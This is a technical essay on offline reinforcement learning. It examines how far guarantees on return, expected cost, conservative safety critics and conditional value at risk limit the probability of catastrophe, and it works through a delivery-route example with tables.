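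The first term is zero only if the best policy earns U in every episode. Catastrophes under the best policy may make it positive. If 0.1% of shortcut trips end in a wreck, the shortcut is optimal and the first term is 0.1%. Ordinary variation in the return also makes the term positive, and can add much more to it. If traffic makes the main road's return vary uniformly between 0.80 and 1.00, the average is still 0.90, but U is now 1 and the first term is 10%, although the main road is as safe as before. If the variation comes from something the operator can observe at the start, such as the length of the trip, using a separate U for each starting state removes that part of the term.

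Even when the first term is zero, a tight bound takes a lot of data. In the bandit with C* = 2, certifying a gap of 0.001 at δ = 0.05 takes about 35 million trips.

The conversion is much stronger when the environment is deterministic. A deterministic policy that always starts from the same state then has a catastrophe either in every episode or in none, so its probability of catastrophe p is either 0 or 1. Any bound below 1 therefore proves that p = 0, and the bound is below 1 whenever ε < J(π*) − L.

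### When the catastrophe comes late

So far, a wreck has meant losing the whole return of an episode. In a longer episode, a catastrophe loses only the reward that would have followed it. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step until a catastrophe ends the rewards. Suppose also that the best policy always collects all 100 and that the certified gap is 2.

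| Step at which the catastrophe happens | Reward lost | Bound on its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2% |
| 51 | 50 | 4% |
| 91 | 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 | none |

A policy could destroy the vehicle on the last step of every episode and still have a return gap of only 1. If a catastrophe can happen at any step, and q_t is the probability of one at step t, the guarantee implies only that the sum of q_t × (101 − t) is at most 2.

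Discounting has a similar effect in tasks without a fixed end. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, an endless episode has a discounted return of 100. A catastrophe that ends the rewards after t steps lowers this return by 100 × 0.99^t, which is 37 after 100 steps and less than 2 after 390. A gap of 2 therefore doesn't bound the probability of a catastrophe after 390 steps, which could be as high as 1.

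The timing of a catastrophe also affects how much data the bound requires. According to the review *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), the best achievable worst-case gap after n episodes of H steps is of order √(H³SC*/n), where S is the number of states. If a catastrophe loses the reward from k steps, dividing this gap by k bounds its probability, so a bound of p requires on the order of H³SC*/(k²p²) episodes. With 100 steps per episode, a bound of p requires 100 times as many episodes if the catastrophe loses the last ten steps' reward as if it loses all the reward, and 10,000 times as many if it loses only the last step's.

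### Making a catastrophe cost more

The obvious fix is to give a catastrophe a return of −M instead of 0. This changes which policy is optimal and, separately, what we can guarantee from the data.

M may need to be much larger than the task's own rewards before the optimal policy is as safe as possible. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that any penalty below the task's own rewards is enough, as long as some policy can reach the goal safely, but taken at face value this is too strong. In the delivery example with a 0.1% wreck rate, the main road is a safe way to the customer and a penalty of −1 is below every other reward. Yet the shortcut's expected return is 0.918, against 0.900 for the main road, and the main road becomes optimal only when M exceeds about 19.

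The required penalty grows as the difference in risk between the actions shrinks. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study undiscounted tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. They give a threshold for the reward in unsafe states:

min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/c }

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards, and D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to reach an end state. The controllability c measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. Each pair of policies has a largest difference in that chance across states, and c is the smallest of these differences. If the reward in unsafe states is below the threshold, every optimal policy minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are.

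With the 3% wreck rate, D is 1 and c is 0.03, so the threshold is −0.92/0.03, or about −31. With a 0.1% wreck rate, it falls to −920. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim the converse, that any reward above the threshold makes the optimal policy unsafe. The delivery example contradicts this, since the main road is already optimal when a wreck scores 0. The threshold is nearly necessary only for the least favourable task rewards. For example, if the main road earned nothing, M would have to exceed 29.75.

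Computing c requires knowing how likely a safe ending is under every policy, which a learner with a fixed log doesn't know. The practical version of the method instead uses the spread of the estimated values, which amounts to assuming that c = 1. It also raises the penalty as the agent accidentally enters unsafe states, which an offline learner can't do during training.

Delay raises the required penalty as well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats deterministic environments in which an unsafe state is permanent and gives a reward of −K at every step. Suppose a catastrophe follows at most h steps after the action that made it unavoidable. The agent can collect at most R_max per step before then, whereas a safe agent collects at least R_min per step forever. Comparing the two discounted totals shows that the safe action is better if

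K > (R_max − R_min)/γ^h − R_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, K must exceed 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps, 1.7 for 100 steps and about 151 for 500 steps.

These thresholds apply to the exactly optimal policy. An offline learner's policy also has a return gap, and the certified gap grows with M because returns now range from −M to 1. The table uses the log of 100 trips on each route and a 3% wreck rate.

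| Penalty M | Logs in which LCB picks the shortcut | Certified gap | Part of the bound that more data cannot remove | Bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 0.42 | 2.2% | 48% |
| 1 | 19% | 0.84 | 1.0% | 45% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 4.6 | 0.18% | 42% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 42 | 0.02% | 42% |

A large enough penalty makes LCB reject the shortcut after a single recorded wreck. This lowers the catastrophe probability averaged over logs from 1.26% to 0.14%, but the bound on p barely changes. The penalty removes nearly all of the first term, but the second stays near 0.42 because the certified gap is proportional to M + 1 and the conversion divides it by M + 0.92. Using the score of the chosen route instead lowers the bound to about 15%, also nearly independent of M.

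The same cancellation occurs in longer episodes. Yin and Wang show that if the total reward of an episode is at most B, the leading term of the gap is at most of order B√(H/(n·d_m)), where d_m is the behaviour policy's smallest probability of visiting any reachable state-action pair at a given step. If a catastrophe lowers the total reward by roughly B, dividing the leading term by B leaves √(H/(n·d_m)), which does not depend on the size of the penalty.

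### Bounds that use the variance

Variance-aware penalties escape part of this cancellation. In Yin and Wang's algorithm, the penalty for a state-action pair with n visits is

2√(Var × ι/n) + 14Hι/n, with ι = log(HSA/δ)

where A is the number of actions. In the delivery example H and S are 1, A is 2 and δ is 0.05, so ι is about 3.7. When a wreck scores −M, the factor H in the second term, which stands for the range of returns, becomes M + 1. The recorded variance of the main road is zero for every M. Its penalty therefore consists only of the second term, and the gap is at most about 103(M + 1)/n. Dividing by the range leaves about 103/n, which falls in proportion to the number of trips instead of its square root.

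The next table converts both kinds of gap into a bound on p. Its entries for small logs are lower than the 42% above because they use the actual number of main-road trips n, while the 42% includes an allowance for an unlucky draw.

| Main-road trips n | Range-based, M = 0 | Range-based, M = 100 | Variance-aware, M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 30% | none |
| 1,000 | 12% | 9.4% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5.4% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
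| 100,000 | 3.2% | 0.96% | 0.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5% | 0.32% | 0.03% |

The variance-aware bound becomes tighter than the range-based one at about 1,200 trips. With a million trips, it is about ten times lower, and most of it is the first term, 0.02/100.92, which a larger M would reduce. Sharper constants in the penalty would lower the figure of 103 by a factor of about four, but the bound would still shrink only as 1/n. A log can't give a much tighter bound, for reasons explained in the section on what a fixed dataset can certify.

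This fast rate depends on the best policy having no catastrophes. If the safest available route has a wreck rate of 0.1% and M is large, the standard deviation of its return is about M√0.001, and the first part of the penalty no longer vanishes. After division by the range, this part adds 4√(0.001 × ι/n) to the bound. With 10,000 trips, the bound is about 1.4%, the sum of 0.1% for the route's own wrecks, 0.24% for the variance and 1.03% for the range.

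Similar results exist for problems with too many states to count visits. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) describes offline bounds that scale with the variance of the comparison policy and aims for only a logarithmic dependence on episode length. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, compare bounds with and without pessimism in a simpler setting, where the log records the cost of every action in each situation. Without pessimism, their bound contains the variance of both the learned policy and the best one. A learned policy that occasionally wrecks the vehicle has a high variance when a wreck scores −M, so that bound is weak in the case that matters. The pessimistic bound contains only the best policy's variance.

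Some of these extensions rely on data that a safety-conscious operator is unlikely to have. Di, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Pessimistic Nonlinear Least-Squares Value Iteration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, weight each record by its estimated variance and obtain a bound that adapts to the problem. They assume that for any two candidate value functions, the average squared difference over the log is at least a fixed fraction κ of the largest squared difference. If two candidates differ only in one hazardous state, κ is at most that state's share of the log. When the log rarely includes that state, κ is tiny and the bound is useless.

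The conversion also applies to the S/N gap that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove for expert logs in one-decision problems. It bounds p by the first term, which includes the expert's own catastrophes, plus a term of order S/N.

### A reward that records only catastrophes

The conversion is exact if the return is 1 for an episode without a catastrophe and 0 for an episode with one. Then J(π) = 1 − p(π), and

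J(π*) − J(π̂) = p(π̂) − p(π*)

Under this reward, the optimal policy has the lowest p, so the suboptimality gap is the excess catastrophe probability over the safest policy. Any guarantee from the earlier sections that bounds the gap by ε gives p(π̂) ≤ p(π*) + ε. The first term in the conversion shrinks to p(π*). Without discounting, a late catastrophe counts as much as an early one. The penalized return, divided by M, approaches the return under this reward as M grows, because everything except the catastrophe penalty becomes negligible.

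For the log of 200 trips, the range-based guarantee still gives only p ≤ 0.42. But catastrophe probabilities are usually close to zero, and small probabilities can be estimated with smaller absolute error. With 10,000 trips, the standard error of an event's estimated frequency is 0.005 if the event has probability 1/2 and 0.0001 if it has probability 0.0001.

To benefit from a small optimal catastrophe probability p(π*), a bound has to scale with the optimal cost. *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023) explains why scaling with the optimal reward is different. If the highest achievable reward is zero, all policies are equally good and there is nothing to learn, but if the lowest achievable cost is zero, a bad policy can still have a high cost. With the catastrophe reward, the optimal return is close to 1, so a bound proportional to √(J(π*)/n) is about as large as one proportional to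 1/√n, whereas one proportional to √(p(π*)/n) can be much smaller.

Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the second kind for their setting with complete feedback. With the catastrophe indicator as the cost, and A actions, it reads

p(π̂) − p(π*) ≲ √( p(π*) × k/n ) + k/n, with k = A log(A|F|/δ)

Here F is the family of functions that the learner can choose from, and ≲ leaves out a constant factor. With two actions, 1,000 candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 records, a bound of order √(k/n) is about 0.046 without its constant. If the safest policy has a catastrophe probability of 0.0001, the new bound is about 0.0026, also without its constant.

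The learner gets this rate by fitting the probabilities with the log loss, which penalises a prediction heavily when it is far from an outcome near 0 or 1. The squared loss, which ordinary Q-learning and conservative Q-learning use, doesn't have this guarantee. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample that becomes quite alarming with catastrophes as the cost. For n = 10,000 records, it has these parts:

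- In the common situation, action 1 has a catastrophe probability of 1/80,000 and action 2 has one of 1/800.
- A rare situation arises once in 10,000 cases, and there both actions have an expected cost of 1/2.
- The learner chooses between the true function and a false one. The false function overrates the risk of action 1 in the common situation, at 1/400, and gives it no risk at all in the rare one.

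If the rare situation occurs once in the log and action 1 goes well there, the true function has a squared error of 1/4 on that record. The false function has no error there, and its small errors on the thousands of common records usually add up to less than 1/4. The learner then picks the false function and takes action 2 in the common situation, where it is 100 times as dangerous as action 1. This happens with probability at least 10%. The two losses give the same estimates when the function is unrestricted, as in a table with a separate entry for each state and action.

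Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to episodes with many steps. They fit Q-values repeatedly with the log loss, and after enough rounds the gap is at most of order

(1/(1 − γ)²) × ( √(v* × C × N/n) + C × N/((1 − γ)² n) )

up to logarithmic factors. v* is the optimal policy's expected cost, N is the logarithm of |F|/δ, and C is a coverage coefficient. The first part vanishes if the best policy never has a catastrophe. As usual without pessimism, C has to cover every policy. With γ = 0.99, the factors of 1 − γ multiply the second part by 100 million, so the log needs far more than 100 million × C × N records before the bound limits anything. The discounting also brings back the problem of timing, since a catastrophe after 500 steps adds only 0.0066 to the cost.

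Wang and colleagues obtain versions for offline reinforcement learning that need data on only one good policy by adding pessimism. However, their algorithms have to search through all the value functions consistent with the log, which is computationally intractable in general.

The catastrophe reward also does not depend on whether the vehicle completes its task. Staying at the depot, if possible, would be optimal, and so would any route without wrecks, however slow. An operator who also wants deliveries needs a reward to maximise and a separate cost to keep below a limit.

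## Do guarantees on expected cost limit the probability of catastrophe?

A constrained Markov decision process gives every step a cost as well as a reward, and the designer sets a limit κ on the total cost. The learner's task is then to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ κ

where the expected cost J_c(π) is the average total cost of an episode under the policy π. Suppose the delivery vehicle has a cost of 1 on a trip that ends in a wreck and 0 on any other trip. Then J_c(π) is the catastrophe probability p(π), and the operator can state directly how much risk is acceptable, without having to find a penalty that produces it.

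The limit matters when the risky option earns more, as the shortcut does at a 0.1% wreck rate (0.919 on average, against 0.900 for the main road). With κ = 0.0005, a policy can take the shortcut on at most half its trips. The best policy takes it on exactly half, by tossing a coin at the depot, and returns 0.9095 on average. In such cases the best policy uses the whole allowance, so the operator should expect a wreck rate of roughly κ.

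### How an offline learner applies the limit

Most methods turn the constraint into a price. They work with the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ(κ − J_c(π))

where the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. In the example, the two routes tie at a price of about 19, which is also the wreck penalty M at which the main road became optimal in the previous section. Below that price the shortcut is best, and above it the main road is. No price makes the coin toss the only best policy, so the algorithms change λ from round to round and average the policies they find along the way.

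The upper limit on λ also matters. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the problem with λ restricted to [0, C] as equivalent to the original, on the grounds that a solution with a positive multiplier is still a solution with the multiplier set to 1. This equivalence fails for small C in the delivery example. When λ is at most 1, always taking the shortcut scores at least 0.918, so the learner takes it on every trip and wrecks at twice the permitted rate. C has to exceed 19 in this example, and an operator with only a log doesn't know that figure.

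An offline learner has to estimate both J and J_c from the log, and underestimating the cost makes a dangerous policy look safe. A pessimistic method therefore adds a penalty to the estimated cost, just as it subtracts one from the estimated reward. If the raised cost is an upper bound for every policy with probability at least 1 − δ over logs, then with at least that probability, any policy whose raised cost is at most κ has a true expected cost of at most κ. This holds even for logs that happen to contain no wrecks.

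With 100 trips on each route and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a penalty of about 0.16 for each of the four estimates (reward and cost on two routes). The main road has no recorded wrecks, but the penalty raises its estimated cost to about 0.16, so the learner cannot show that either route meets a limit κ below that. Certifying the main road at κ = 0.01 this way takes about 25,400 trips on it. Bounds designed for rare events, covered in the section on what a fixed dataset can certify, need far fewer.

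Upper bounds on cost favour familiar routes, just as lower bounds on reward do. In the log with 900 shortcut trips, 27 of them wrecks, and 100 main-road trips without a wreck, the upper bound on cost is about 0.083 for the shortcut and 0.16 for the main road. If the cost limit κ is 0.1, only the shortcut qualifies. The learner then takes the shortcut despite its 3% wreck rate, and the guarantee holds because 3% is below 10%.

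### Alternating between policy and price

For larger problems, Wu, Zhang, Yang and Wang combined pessimism with a multiplier in 2021, under the name pessimistic dual value iteration, and *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) treats the linear case. The method of Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, allows general function approximation. It starts from a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, and each round runs as follows:

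1. Fit a reward critic, a function that estimates Q-values for the current policy. The fit minimises the violation of the Bellman recursion plus the average amount by which the policy's actions score above the logged actions, so it tends to underrate the policy.
2. Fit a cost critic with the sign of that second term reversed, so that it tends to overrate the policy's cost.
3. Estimate the policy's expected cost again with a separate procedure that aims for accuracy and does not lean either way.
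4. If that estimate is above κ, set λ to its maximum B. Otherwise set it to 0.
5. Move the policy towards actions that score well on reward minus λ times cost.

The second term in step 1 is the one that conservative Q-learning adds to its training objective.

The output is a mixture of the policies from all rounds. At the start of each episode, the operator draws one of them at random and follows it to the end. In the delivery example, if the policy responded fully to the price each time, the rounds would alternate between always taking the main road and always taking the shortcut, and the mixture would have a cost of 0.0005. The guarantee covers this mixture, but an operator who deployed only the policy from the last round would have an even chance of getting one whose cost is twice the limit.

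Step 3 uses an accurate estimate of the cost because the penalty weight λ depends on whether the cost is above or below the limit. Underestimating the alternatives does no harm when a learner only chooses a policy, but errors in either direction do harm when it sets λ. Overestimating the cost raises λ and gives up return, while underestimating it lowers λ and lets the policy break the limit.

The coverage assumption is much stronger than in the earlier theorems because an accurate estimate needs data. Hong and colleagues require the log to cover every candidate policy, whereas the lower-confidence-bound methods needed it to cover only one good policy. The assumption fails if some candidate takes a frozen river crossing that no driver ever tried. To restore it, the operator can either remove such policies from the candidates or use a log that includes the dangerous behaviour.

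Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, avoid this by not evaluating the intermediate policies. They write the problem as a linear program over occupancy measures, which give the discounted share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair. The learner searches for weights w(s, a) that turn the log's shares into those of a good policy, and estimates that policy's cost as the weighted average of the recorded costs. The log has to cover only one optimal policy. The largest weight needed for that policy is the coverage coefficient C*, and the learner must know an upper bound on it.

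With limited families of functions, this approach may settle on a suboptimal combination of policy and multipliers, even if the families contain the optimal policy's weights and values. Ko and colleagues identify a stronger condition on the families that rules this out. Earlier methods also learned the weights first and then imitated the logged data in proportion to them. Ko and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which the imitation step returns a suboptimal policy with constant probability, even though the same weights would give the optimal policy if the data distribution were known. Their method instead searches over policies directly.

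### Small violation and zero violation

With suitable data, Hong and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the mixture π̄ satisfies both

J(π̄) ≥ J(π*) − O(ε) and J_c(π̄) ≤ κ + O(ε)

where π* is the best policy that meets the limit and O(ε) means at most a constant times ε. The second inequality allows a small violation. If κ is 0.001 and the allowance is 0.01, the learned policy may cause a catastrophe on 1.1% of trips, which is eleven times the limit. An allowance that is negligible for return can be larger than the whole budget for catastrophes.

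The main theorem relies on Slater's condition, which requires some policy to stay below the limit with room to spare. Let σ be this slack, meaning κ minus the lowest expected cost of any policy. Expressed through σ, the number of records that Hong and colleagues ask for is of order

C² log(|F||Π||W|/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁶ σ² ε²)

Here C measures coverage, and F, Π and W are the families of value functions, policies and weights. Slater's condition fails if the operator wants κ = 0, because no policy can have a cost below zero. They describe the condition as mild because, if any policy meets the limit, loosening κ slightly creates some slack, but for catastrophes, loosening the limit means accepting some of them.

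A small limit κ also greatly increases the data required. Since costs cannot be negative, σ is at most κ, and the violation ε must be well below κ for the guarantee to be meaningful. The required number of records therefore grows at least as fast as 1/κ⁴. For a problem with one decision, κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the factor 1/(σ²ε²) is at least 10 billion, before multiplying by the coverage and logarithmic terms. With γ = 0.99 it is 10²². No real log would contain this much data, but the condition is only sufficient, and a learner may do well with far less.

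Zero violation means that J_c(π̄) is at most κ, with no added error term. Catastrophes can still happen. The usual way to get zero violation is to run the algorithm with a stricter limit κ − η, where the margin η is large enough to cover the estimation error. In the delivery example with κ = 0.0005 and an error of up to 0.0001, the stricter limit is 0.0004. The learner then takes the shortcut on 40% of trips instead of 50%, which lowers the return by about 0.002.

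In general, the return lost to the margin η depends on the slack σ. In episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, mixing the best policy with the safest one, with weight η/σ on the safest, lowers the cost by at least η and the return by at most ηH/σ. To keep this loss within ε, the margin can be at most εσ/H, so the learner has to estimate costs to within that amount. Since the data needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, zero violation should take H²/σ² times as many episodes as small violation.

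*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves bounds with exactly this ratio for a learner that gathers its own data. With S states and A actions, its method needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes when it may violate the limit by ε, and SAH⁵/(ε²σ²) when it may not violate it at all. With H = 100 and a slack σ of 0.01, the second number is 100 million times the first. The increase isn't just an artefact of the proof, since a lower bound for discounted problems has the same dependence on ε and σ, even if the learner can sample any state and action at will.

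The table leaves out constants, logarithms and coverage coefficients. In every row, the learned policy's return is within about ε of the return of either the best policy that meets the limit or the chosen comparison policy.

| Guarantee | What the data must cover | Bound on expected cost | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, main theorem | every candidate policy | κ + O(ε) | 1/((1 − γ)⁶σ²ε²) |
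| The same method with a stricter limit | every candidate policy | κ | same order |
| The same method, any comparison policy, no slack needed | every candidate policy | κ + O(ε) | grows as 1/ε⁴ |
| Ko and colleagues | one optimal policy | near κ | grows as 1/ε² |
| Liu and colleagues, small violation | the learner gathers its own data | κ + ε | SAH³/ε² |
| Liu and colleagues, zero violation | the learner gathers its own data | κ | SAH⁵/(σ²ε²) |

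The stricter limit does not weaken Hong and colleagues' guarantee because their main theorem already includes the factor 1/σ². An earlier offline method by Le and colleagues also needs data on every policy, and its bound grows as 1/(1 − γ)¹⁰.

### From expected cost to probability

When the only cost is a single cost of 1 at the catastrophe, and there is no discounting, the theorems bound p, the learned policy's probability of catastrophe. With probability at least 1 − δ, p is at most κ plus any permitted violation. This upper limit can be used in the bound for T trips from the section on the confidence level. Of the guarantees so far, this one is the most useful to an operator who also cares about return, because it limits the risk no matter how much return taking it would bring.

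Often the cost instead counts unsafe steps. Suppose the total cost of an episode is at least 1 whenever a catastrophe happens. Markov's inequality says that the chance of a non-negative quantity reaching 1 is at most its average, so

p(π) ≤ Pr(total cost ≥ 1) ≤ J_c(π) ≤ κ

This bound gives no information when the cost limit κ is 1 or more. Hong and colleagues used limits of 10, 20 and 40 in one set of simulated robot tasks. An average cost of 10 could come from ten unsafe steps in every episode or from 100 unsafe steps in a tenth of episodes, and both satisfy a limit of 10.

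A designer can give a catastrophe a much higher cost than an ordinary unsafe step. If a catastrophe always adds at least 100 to the total cost, Markov's inequality gives p ≤ κ/100. But the error of a range-based estimate grows in proportion, so the same cancellation occurs as in the previous section. Some costs don't record catastrophes at all. In one of the simulated tasks, the cost is for exceeding a speed limit, and a constraint on speeding bounds the probability of a crash only if one knows how speeding and crashes are related.

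Discounting further weakens the limit that a bound on expected cost places on the probability of catastrophe, because it shrinks the cost of a late catastrophe just as it shrinks the lost reward. The table shows how high that probability can be when a catastrophe costs 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the expected discounted cost is 0.01.

| Step of the catastrophe | Its weight in the cost | Largest probability the limit allows |
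|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 0.134 | 7.5% |
| 300 | 0.049 | 20% |
| 400 | 0.018 | 56% |
| 459 or later | below 0.01 | 100% |

Ko and colleagues require the discounted total of a signal to exceed a threshold, which has the same effect as limiting expected cost. For example, the signal can be 1 on every step before the catastrophe and 0 from then on. If the catastrophe happens at step t, the signal's discounted total, multiplied by 1 − γ, is 1 − γ^t. Requiring this quantity to average at least 1 − κ therefore limits the discounted catastrophe probability to κ.

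If episodes never exceed 200 steps, the operator can correct for the discount by lowering the cost limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, a discounted cost of at most 0.00135 ensures that p is at most 1%. The operator can also raise the discount factor. At 0.999, a discounted cost of 0.01 allows a probability of 1.2% at step 200. But in the bound by Hong and colleagues, going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the required data by a million if the slack stays the same. The finite-horizon formulation that Liu and colleagues use has no discounting, and its guarantees depend on episode length through powers of H instead.

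An expected cost is also an average over the situations the vehicle meets. Suppose the roads are icy on 1% of days, and a policy wrecks the vehicle on half its icy trips and never otherwise. Its catastrophe probability is 0.5%, which meets a limit of 1%. The operator could add a separate constraint for icy days, and the bound by Hong and colleagues depends on the number of constraints only through a logarithm. But to keep the risk on icy days at or below 1%, the probability that a trip is icy and ends in a wreck must be at most 0.0001. The slack in that constraint is then also at most 0.0001, so the data requirement rises steeply again.

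### Critics that overestimate danger

Neural networks cannot use counts to compute upper bounds on cost, just as they cannot use them to compute lower bounds on reward. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the regulariser from conservative Q-learning with its sign reversed. The method works online and aims to limit failures while the agent is still learning, although an offline log can supply some of the initial data. The only safety information is a signal that equals 1 at a catastrophic failure, such as a robot falling over, and 0 otherwise.

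The safety critic Q_C(s, a) estimates the probability of a later failure after taking action a in state s. Each round of training solves objective (2) of conservative Q-learning with −α in place of α. When each entry of a table can vary separately, the solution is

Q̂_C(s, a) = target + α ( π(a|s)/π̂_β(a|s) − 1 )

Once α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, the policy's average estimate is too high, but the bound again doesn't cover each action. Take the log in which drivers used the shortcut on 80% of trips, with a 3% wreck rate, and a policy that uses each route half the time. With α = 0.1, the critic's estimates are:

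| | Shortcut | Main road | Average over the policy's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure probability | 0.03 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Correction | −0.0375 | +0.15 | +0.05625 |
| Estimate | −0.0075 | 0.15 | 0.07125 |

The average estimate is well above the true average, as intended. But the critic estimates a negative failure probability for the dangerous route and 15% for the safe one.

This matters because the method uses the estimates one action at a time. Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and executes it only if Q̂_C(s, a) is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. In the example, any threshold from 0 to just under 0.15 lets the shortcut through and blocks the main road. If the policy already took the shortcut every time, its estimate would be 0.055, which is too high again. So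 the bound applies to the estimate averaged over the policy's actions, but the filter relies on comparisons between individual actions, which the bound doesn't cover.

The main theorem also concerns the average. It bounds the failure probability of the policy after an update, with high probability, by

κ + e − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2m) × γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here e is the sampling error, Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the effect of the policy's actions on failure, and m limits how far the policy can move in one update. ε_C is the largest change in failure probability, in any state, from taking one step with the new policy. Bharadhwaj and colleagues choose α so that the Δ term outweighs the last term, which leaves a bound of κ.

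The experimental settings make it hard for Δ to cancel the last term. With γ = 0.99 and m = 0.01, that term is about 1,400 times ε_C, and Δ has to be at least 14 times ε_C to cancel it. The only guaranteed bound on ε_C is 2, so a guarantee in advance would need Δ to be at least 28. If the critic's estimates stay between 0 and 1, Δ can't exceed 2. The theorem may still be informative if ε_C is as small as, say, 0.01, but ε_C can't be computed before the update.

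Bharadhwaj and colleagues define the failure probability without discounting, but their proof uses discounted values. Their episodes had 500 steps and their limit was 0.03. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure after step 348 adds less than 0.03 to the discounted sum, so the bound would allow such a failure in every episode.

The measured results are better than this theory suggests. On simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method reduced the catastrophic failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar task performance. Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with a limit of 0, quite a few failures remained, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to errors in the critic early in training. The average failure rate fell below the specified limit after about 500 episodes.

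Part of that improvement came from failing, which an offline learner can't do before deployment. If the log contains no failures, the critic's targets are all 0, leaving only the correction for how often each action occurs.

### A critic assumed to be perfect

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) bases its guarantee on a different method, called SQRL. The agent first learns a safety critic where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator. It then learns a new task while a filter removes every action whose estimated failure probability reaches a threshold ε. The paper suggests that the earlier experience could also come from offline data on safety incidents, such as car accidents.

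Their Lemma 1 says that any policy filtered in this way has a discounted failure probability of at most ε. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The critic is exactly right for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failure state does so with a probability greater than ε.
- The earlier data cover all states and actions that the agent meets in the new task.
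- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

Srinivasan and colleagues say they make these assumptions only for the analysis, not in their experiments. Under the first assumption, the lemma has no estimation error to bound, but estimation error is the main difficulty in learning from a fixed log. Conservative safety critics, by contrast, are designed to account for it by erring on the side of caution on average.

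The assumption about failure probabilities excludes problems where catastrophes are rare. With the default threshold of 0.1, it excludes the delivery example, where a shortcut trip fails 3% of the time. The proof depends mainly on this assumption. If every possible failure had a probability above ε/γ, an exact critic would block each action that could fail at the next step, and the filtered agent would never fail.

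What the filter permits when rare failures do exist depends on the discount, and SQRL's is heavy. The default is 0.7, so a failure ten steps ahead counts less than 3%. Suppose an agent takes a 3% risk of failure at every step. Its discounted failure probability is

0.03 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.97) ≈ 0.065

This is below 0.1, so an exact critic lets the agent continue. Over a 100-step episode, the length of the task in which a robot hand rotates a cube, the agent fails with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, even though the lemma's conclusion holds for it. The filter allows a constant risk of up to about 4.8% per step.

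The filter helped considerably in the experiments. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of the time while it learned. A simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning to run faster, roughly a third as often as with the same learning method without a safety critic. As intended, the agent took the long way around the lava when the threshold was 0.05 and went between the pits when it was 0.2. The threshold therefore controlled risk, but it wasn't the probability of failure in an episode, and Srinivasan and colleagues tuned both it and the discount for each task during the earlier training, where failures did no damage.

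## Do guarantees on the worst episodes do better?

Limiting expected cost requires a log that records costs. Another family of methods needs only the return, which it averages over the worst episodes instead of all of them.

A policy's return distribution gives the probability of each return that one episode can produce. Its cumulative distribution function F(x) is the probability that the return is at most x. The quantile at level τ, written F⁻¹(τ), is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least τ. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the lowest quantiles:

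CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(τ) dτ

Conditional value at risk (CVaR_α) is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes, and at α = 1 it equals the expected return. On the shortcut with a 3% wreck rate, the worst 5% of trips are the 3% that end in a wreck and earn 0, plus another 2% that earn 0.92. CVaR_0.05 is therefore 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.368.

| Tail level α | Main road | Shortcut, 3% wreck rate | Shortcut, 0.1% wreck rate |
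|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.919 |
| 0.05 | 0.900 | 0.368 | 0.902 |
| 0.01 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.828 |

### From the worst episodes to a probability

Suppose again that every episode with a catastrophe returns at most L and every other episode at most U, with L below U. If the catastrophe probability p is at most α, take all the catastrophes and add enough other episodes to make up a fraction α. The average return of this group is at most (pL + (α − p)U)/α. CVaR_α cannot be higher than that, because no other group of the same size has a lower average than the worst episodes. Solving for p gives

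p ≤ α (U − CVaR_α) / (U − L)

If p is α or more, the worst α fraction of episodes can consist entirely of catastrophes, so CVaR_α is at most L. So if CVaR_α is above L, p must be below α, and the inequality then gives a tighter upper bound on p.

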